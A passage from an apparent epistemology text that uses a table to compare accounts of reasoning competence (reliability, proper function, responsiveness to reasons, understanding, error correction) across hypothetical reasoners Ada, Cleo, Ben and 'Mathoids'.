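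It is also reasonable to expect ordinary reasoners to be able to correct mistakes, as long as they need to correct only mistakes of a familiar kind. A child who counts her fingers again already has some of this ability, though she could not inspect a proof.

The table gives the verdicts for Ben at his school, supposing that he learned the check by trial and error.

| What competence is | Ada and Cleo | Ben | Mathoids | Does it explain why Ben is worse? | Does it demand too much? |
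|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A primitive | Competent | Not competent, by stipulation | Not competent, by stipulation | No, it restates the difference | No |
| Reliability integrated with practical success | Competent | Depends on how wide his surroundings are | Competent only if well integrated | Only over wide surroundings | No |
| Proper function | Competent | Competent | Perhaps on Plantinga's view; on Graham's, not at first | No | No, though it requires a history |
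| A competence to know | Competent, except perhaps in very long proofs | Competent only if he knows | Competent only if they know | No, it restates the difference | Only for very long deductions |
| Responsiveness to reasons | Competent | Not competent | Unclear | Yes | Not for proof, but a strict version does for perception |
| Understanding why a step works | Competent, leaving basic steps aside | Not competent | Not competent if the theorem needs a simpler explanation | Yes | Yes, as a condition on all justified belief |
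| Ability to correct mistakes | Competent | Not competent while he relies only on his own method | Able to correct a conviction given a counterexample | In part | Not for familiar mistakes |
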